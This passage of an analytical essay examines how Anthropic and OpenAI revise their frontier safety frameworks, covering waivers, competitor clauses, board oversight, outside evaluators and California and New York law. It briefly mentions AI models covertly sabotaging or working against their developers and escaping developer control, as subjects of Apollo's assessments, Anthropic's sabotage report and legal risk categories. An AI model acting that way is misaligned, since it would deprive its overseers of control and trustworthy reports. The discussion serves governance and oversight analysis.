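Mowshowitz sees less value in the flexible version. Because the policy relies on "strong" arguments and Anthropic can change the text at any time, he thinks outsiders ultimately have to trust the company. He calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He expects it to influence what Anthropic does, but sees little in it that would stop the company from doing what it already believed was right.

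The 2024 review partly supports both sides. Missing a three-month deadline by three days probably made no difference to anyone's safety, and the extra work on elicitation may have helped. But Anthropic then doubled the interval to six months, and it resolved the dispute over placeholder tasks by making the policy less specific. Each change may have been sensible, but if a company keeps revising its rules to fit what its staff did, the rules stop constraining the staff. Outsiders can at least raise this objection because Anthropic published both the lapses and the changes.

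Flexible wording can also make a company more cautious. The phrase "observe or expect" allowed Anthropic to declare the threshold met before the measured pace had clearly doubled. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30 so that safety and security could keep up. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause even when no written commitment requires it.

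Outsiders can't easily check that kind of judgement, though. Zinner points out that Anthropic announced the determination without saying which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected. METR saw more, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing forecasts for future models. Flexible wording seems worth the risk when the decision-makers explain how they read it and an outsider can examine the evidence. For the November declaration, Anthropic only partly explained its reading, and METR was the only outsider that could examine the evidence.

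### Code for the structure, people for the substance

A developer doesn't have to choose one form for the whole policy. It can have people make the judgements and a computer check that they made every one, in the right order and about the right model. Heron's release file might work like this:

| Part of the file | What people decide | What the computer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Whether the tests brought out most of what Heron can do | The tests are recent and used the exact version up for release |
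| Capability threshold | Whether Heron could "significantly help" a novice | Someone has answered "yes", "no" or "can't rule out", and given reasons |
| Safeguards | Whether the pass marks "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Staff set the pass marks before testing, and Heron met them |
| Exemptions | Whether the reason justifies the extra risk | Each has a named owner and an end date that hasn't passed |

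If an answer is missing, the computer holds the release. If someone enters "can't rule out", it requires the same safeguards as for "yes", so the precautionary classification is the default. People can still be wrong about Heron, but they can't skip the question, and a reviewer can later see who answered it and why.

Parts of this arrangement already exist. OpenAI now requires a safety case for research jobs that use agents, and software could block any job that lacks one. Anthropic plans to hire an outside reviewer about once a year to assess whether it has followed its main procedures. The reviewer won't judge whether the decisions were good, which is left to the experts who review its Risk Reports. Software could do some of the procedural checking every day.

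In Soni's paper, the Antahkarana software may tighten its own policy automatically if the change passes its tests, but a person must approve any loosening. In one demonstration, the software lowered the risk score that triggers a notification from 0.80 to 0.59. A developer could similarly let software lower an alert threshold after a surprising test result, but require people to approve raising it.

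However, a stricter release rule isn't always safer. The rule that outside testers may use only approved models tightened the policy, but it left Heron with no route to release and kept out testers who might have found something wrong with the model. Before any new rule takes effect, the developer should rerun the check for a route to release and have a person review every case that has lost its route.

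A dishonest or careless answer is harder to prevent. If a manager enters "no" for "significantly help" to meet a Friday launch date, the computer will apply the wrong safeguards and the file will still look complete. The developer can make this less likely by having a second expert answer before seeing the first answer, and having the computer hold the release if the two disagree.

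## Who can change a threshold or waive a gate?

If Heron doesn't meet a rule, a manager may not need to enter a false answer to get it through, because someone at the company can change the rule. Suppose the framework requires a filter that blocks 95% of harmful requests, and Heron's filter blocks 90%. The developer can improve the filter to 95% or lower the requirement to 90%. Either way, s ≥ R(c) then holds and Heron passes. The seven consistency tests give the same result in both cases, although lowering the requirement lets through twice as many harmful requests as improving the filter.

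A waiver has the same effect for a single model, but it at least leaves a record that Heron failed. Under an amended rule, Heron is recorded as having passed, and a reader needs the old rule, the date of the change and the date of the release to spot the amendment. Anthropic makes this fairly easy because it keeps its old policies online and publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller revisions. A developer could go further and publish, with each release, whether the model would have passed under its previous rules.

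### Which insiders count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14. It changed a footnote about the ASL-3 security standard, which covers theft of a model's weights. The old footnote excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision. On May 22, it activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, for Claude Opus 4.

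Anthropic said it made the change because a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to give many people an unguarded model. That reason would have been just as good a year earlier, so the timing invites suspicion. If Anthropic already met the old standard, it didn't need the change to release Opus 4. Otherwise, the change spared it from having to either delay the model or break its policy. Anthropic's public notice doesn't establish whether it met the old standard.

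### From a promise to pause to public goals

Anthropic described the second version of its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. It dropped that language in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

Anthropic replaced it with the Risk Reports, firm promises to delay that depend on what competitors do, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic publicly grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding.

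The goals vary in how much they demand. By April, Anthropic had met one by launching ambitious research projects on information security and another by finishing an internal report on data retention. It then replaced the information security goal with more detailed goals for the projects. This was an improvement because starting a project doesn't protect model weights.

The rewrite also replaced AI R&D-4, which Anthropic had struggled to rule out for Claude Opus 4.6, and the threshold above it with a single, more demanding one. This change came two weeks after Anthropic published its sabotage report on that model, and it ended the requirement to write an affirmative case. Anthropic did add a category for sabotage by its models, and Risk Reports include some of the same material as the affirmative case.

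*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the change, gives Anthropic's reasons. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But its models approached thresholds without clearly crossing them. They passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but those tests weren't enough to show that it was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. Meanwhile, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and some of the protections needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company to build.

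Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

These reasons rest on an argument about collective action. The total risk depends on every developer, so if Anthropic stops and the others don't, companies that may be less careful will still build the dangerous models. Anthropic would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

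Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if nobody pauses and 2% if everybody does. If Anthropic pausing alone would lower it to 9%, the pause still helps, though at a high cost to the company. If pausing alone would raise it to 11%, because a careless rival takes the lead, the pause does harm. Anthropic's case for dropping the commitment is much stronger in the second situation. But every developer can describe itself as the careful one, and each has a commercial interest in believing it.

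### What GovAI and the critics made of it

GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund were rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They point out that the old promise was always conditional. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for imminent catastrophe. The second version extended this to cases where any competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. If Anthropic had loosened its restrictions on those grounds, it would also have had to press the US government to regulate.

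Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that each model added little risk, even when it added a lot. The old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since the declaration would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

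They also see losses in giving up the public promise to pause. Breaking it would have drawn scrutiny and possibly regulators, and keeping it would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. A Risk Report that finds the risk too high but defends the release anyway won't have the same effect. They wish Anthropic had made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for safety goals or board approval for models above a certain capability. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should be pushing harder for regulation.

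Other critics are harsher. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who says that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance about risk. Calvin also points to Anthropic's huge spending on computing power and on speeding up AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly decisions the company had made, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

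Anthropic paused general releases in November, nine months after giving up the promise, which weakens the claim that the company would stop only if a document required it to. The pause doesn't resolve the complaint about trust, though. Many people had read the old policy as binding, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic failed to correct them. Those people now have less reason to rely on Anthropic's newer promises, including those in version 3.0.

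### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has said that the company may relax its safeguards in an area of capability if another frontier developer develops or releases a system at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The three conditions already described also apply: overall risk must not meaningfully increase, OpenAI must make a public announcement, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI must also share information to support the last of these.

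Fortune (2025) reported that the change meant OpenAI would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. This summary is fair but incomplete, because the clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but not to remove them entirely.

These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's second version, which didn't require Anthropic to stay ahead of the competitor. But OpenAI makes all the judgements itself. The clause doesn't require an outsider to confirm what the competitor did, or require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the competitor later improves.

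OpenAI could also reach the same result less visibly. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". This is part of the ordinary review, and the framework doesn't apply the three conditions to it. OpenAI may intend the clause to cover any such reasoning. As written, though, the group could find weaker safeguards sufficient because of a competitor's model, and OpenAI could treat this as a normal approval that needs no announcement.

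### How small additions become a large risk

Clauses like this can weaken standards across the industry, as Stelling and colleagues warned, because each developer measures marginal risk against a baseline set by the others.

Suppose the models now on the market create a 1% chance a year of a mass-casualty attack, and each developer may release a model that raises the current risk by no more than a tenth. If each release adds the maximum, the risk rises to 1.1%, then 1.21%, then 1.33%, and reaches about 2.6% after ten releases, even though each developer followed its rule and can truthfully say that its own model made little difference.

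OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the rival slows this down but doesn't prevent it. If three developers have filters that each block 95% of harmful requests, and a fourth releases a similar model with a filter that blocks 60%, the first three could each drop to 65% and remain more protective than the fourth. They would then let through seven times as many harmful requests. They would still have to show that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, but each could argue that attackers would otherwise use the fourth model.

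That argument fails if the fourth developer later fixes its filter. The other three would then be the weak ones, and each could point to the other two.

Developers could keep the baseline from rising with each release by fixing its date. If the baseline were 1% and the shared limit 1.1%, ten developers together could add only 0.1 percentage points of risk, however many models they released. OpenAI already uses a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, for its biology threshold, but not in its clause about competitors.

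A shared limit needs someone to set it and divide it up, which no company can do alone. It would be easier to give each adjustment an expiry date. If an adjustment expired after three months unless the developer confirmed that the rival's model was still poorly protected, a temporary lapse by one company couldn't permanently lower the standard for the rest.

Competition can also raise standards. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic committed to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. GovAI hopes other companies will copy this commitment. It raises standards only if some company adopts better safeguards first, and Anthropic's new policy gives it less reason to do so. Anthropic used to start from strong protections that it could relax if others lagged behind, but now it starts from weaker ones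 and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

OpenAI has since called for common rules as well. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that the company wants international standards partly to solve collective-action problems. In November, OpenAI proposed that every leading developer prove its safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. That proposal had a similar aim, which РБК-Україна describes as keeping cautious companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. There would be much less excuse for clauses like OpenAI's if thresholds bound every developer.

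### Who proposes, approves and oversees

At both companies, executives decide whether a model passes, and the board's role is mainly to oversee them.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | Internal experts, with colleagues looking for weaknesses | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together | The chief executive or a delegate |
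| Who oversees the decision? | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The board's Safety and Security Committee |
| Who must approve reliance on a competitor's conduct? | The board and the Trust | The clause names nobody beyond the usual decision-makers |
| What can staff see? | Staff with regular clearance get the full Risk Report | Staff can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation |

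Anthropic's most useful check is in the fourth row. Executives who want to release a model can't justify it by saying that others are worse unless people outside management agree. In April 2026, version 3.2 gave the Trust more power. According to Anthropic, the Trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. Without this change, executives could have chosen the reviewers themselves and commissioned reviews only when the policy required them.

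OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, which amounts to a power to waive the gate. The company's November account of its new reviews is looser than the framework. In it, OpenAI says that determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. "May" could mean that some decisions to advance a model skip the group, which is the gate's main adviser, or only that minor decisions don't need its review.

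OpenAI's other policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, has a more formal process for changes. The advisory group, several named executives or the company's leadership can propose a change, and the legal department oversees the process. OpenAI presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes them with a justification within 30 days. The document doesn't say that either body can block a change.

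### What outside reviewers may see and publish

An outsider can catch an unannounced waiver only by seeing the evidence that the executives saw. Anthropic promises reviewers of its Risk Reports a version with few or no redactions and expects them to publish a review of its reasoning and decisions. Anthropic says these reviewers must have no major conflicts of interest. The policy requires such a review only in narrow circumstances, so the Trust's new power to request one could matter more than that requirement.

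On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inside of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

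The publishing terms are more detailed than usual for such agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's account of its own terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect what it can conclude. It can publish what it learns from talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

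In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to have embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of that pledge. The assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the agreements a retreat from the pledge.

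Mowshowitz objects that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. If OpenAI's leadership overruled the Safety Advisory Group, the assessors might find the resulting misbehaviour in a model, but nobody has asked them to look for the decision itself. Transluce's follow-up, planned for early 2027, comes closest to such a check, because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions.

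### What the law adds

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own framework risked little more than embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, changed that for the largest developers. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice gives them a way to show that they comply.

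| | Must the developer follow its own framework? | Must it disclose changes? | Must it submit to an audit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Yes. It must publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | No, but it must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, in similar terms | Yes, in similar terms | No |
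| EU code of practice | Yes, for companies that sign | Mainly to the EU's AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | Not of its compliance, but outsiders must usually help test its models |

The table leaves out Illinois' SB 315. None of the three measures in the table gives an outsider the right to check that a developer kept to its framework, so the main thing to look for in SB 315, or any other addition to these rules, is whether it does.

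These laws require a developer to follow its own rules but let it write most of them. Heron's developer could lower its filter requirement from 95% to 90%, release Heron the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later without missing California's deadline. If SB 53 had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could lawfully have waited until after it launched Opus 4 to explain its change to the insider rule. A law could prevent this by making amendments take effect only after a notice period, or by applying the old rule to any model already in testing.

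The state laws might also not last. Calvin objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which he says would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz judged the bill not clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. Anthropic's chief executive sets out his own principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back.

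### How large is a catastrophe?

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

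OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts much higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic gave similar figures as examples in its first policy. The AI Act has no figure and defines systemic risk by a model's reach and its possible effects on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

Suppose an attack planned with Heron's help could kill 200 people. This would be catastrophic under California's definition, but not severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework alone. OpenAI's voluntary definition can also be broader than California's. If criminals used Heron for a million small frauds that together cost $300 billion, the total would reach OpenAI's threshold, but any single incident might not reach California's.

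This mismatch is one reason OpenAI published the separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The new framework uses the legal scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion, although its example mentions only deaths, while the statute also counts serious injuries. OpenAI explains that its older Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, doesn't depend on legal limits on computing power, and is meant to develop with the company's practice. OpenAI also uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

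Keeping two documents lets a company experiment with its voluntary policy without breaching the law each time. But a regulator may not be able to enforce the stricter promises. OpenAI names the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. The top cyber tier in that document has the same wording as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, but without the requirement to halt development. OpenAI promises there only that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels.

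So if OpenAI broke its own rule by continuing some development of Astra, it probably didn't break the framework that California law requires it to follow. A court might interpret the framework more broadly, since OpenAI also writes that the two documents together describe its practices. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework, and Calvin complains that it contains nothing binding about internal deployment.

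On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, in the first major state lawsuit over these incidents. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents and reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. The California Attorney General's Office says in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found.

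Neither of those claims depends on where OpenAI set its thresholds. If the court accepts them, a developer could be liable for a badly monitored test even if its framework allowed the test, and amending the framework beforehand would be no defence.
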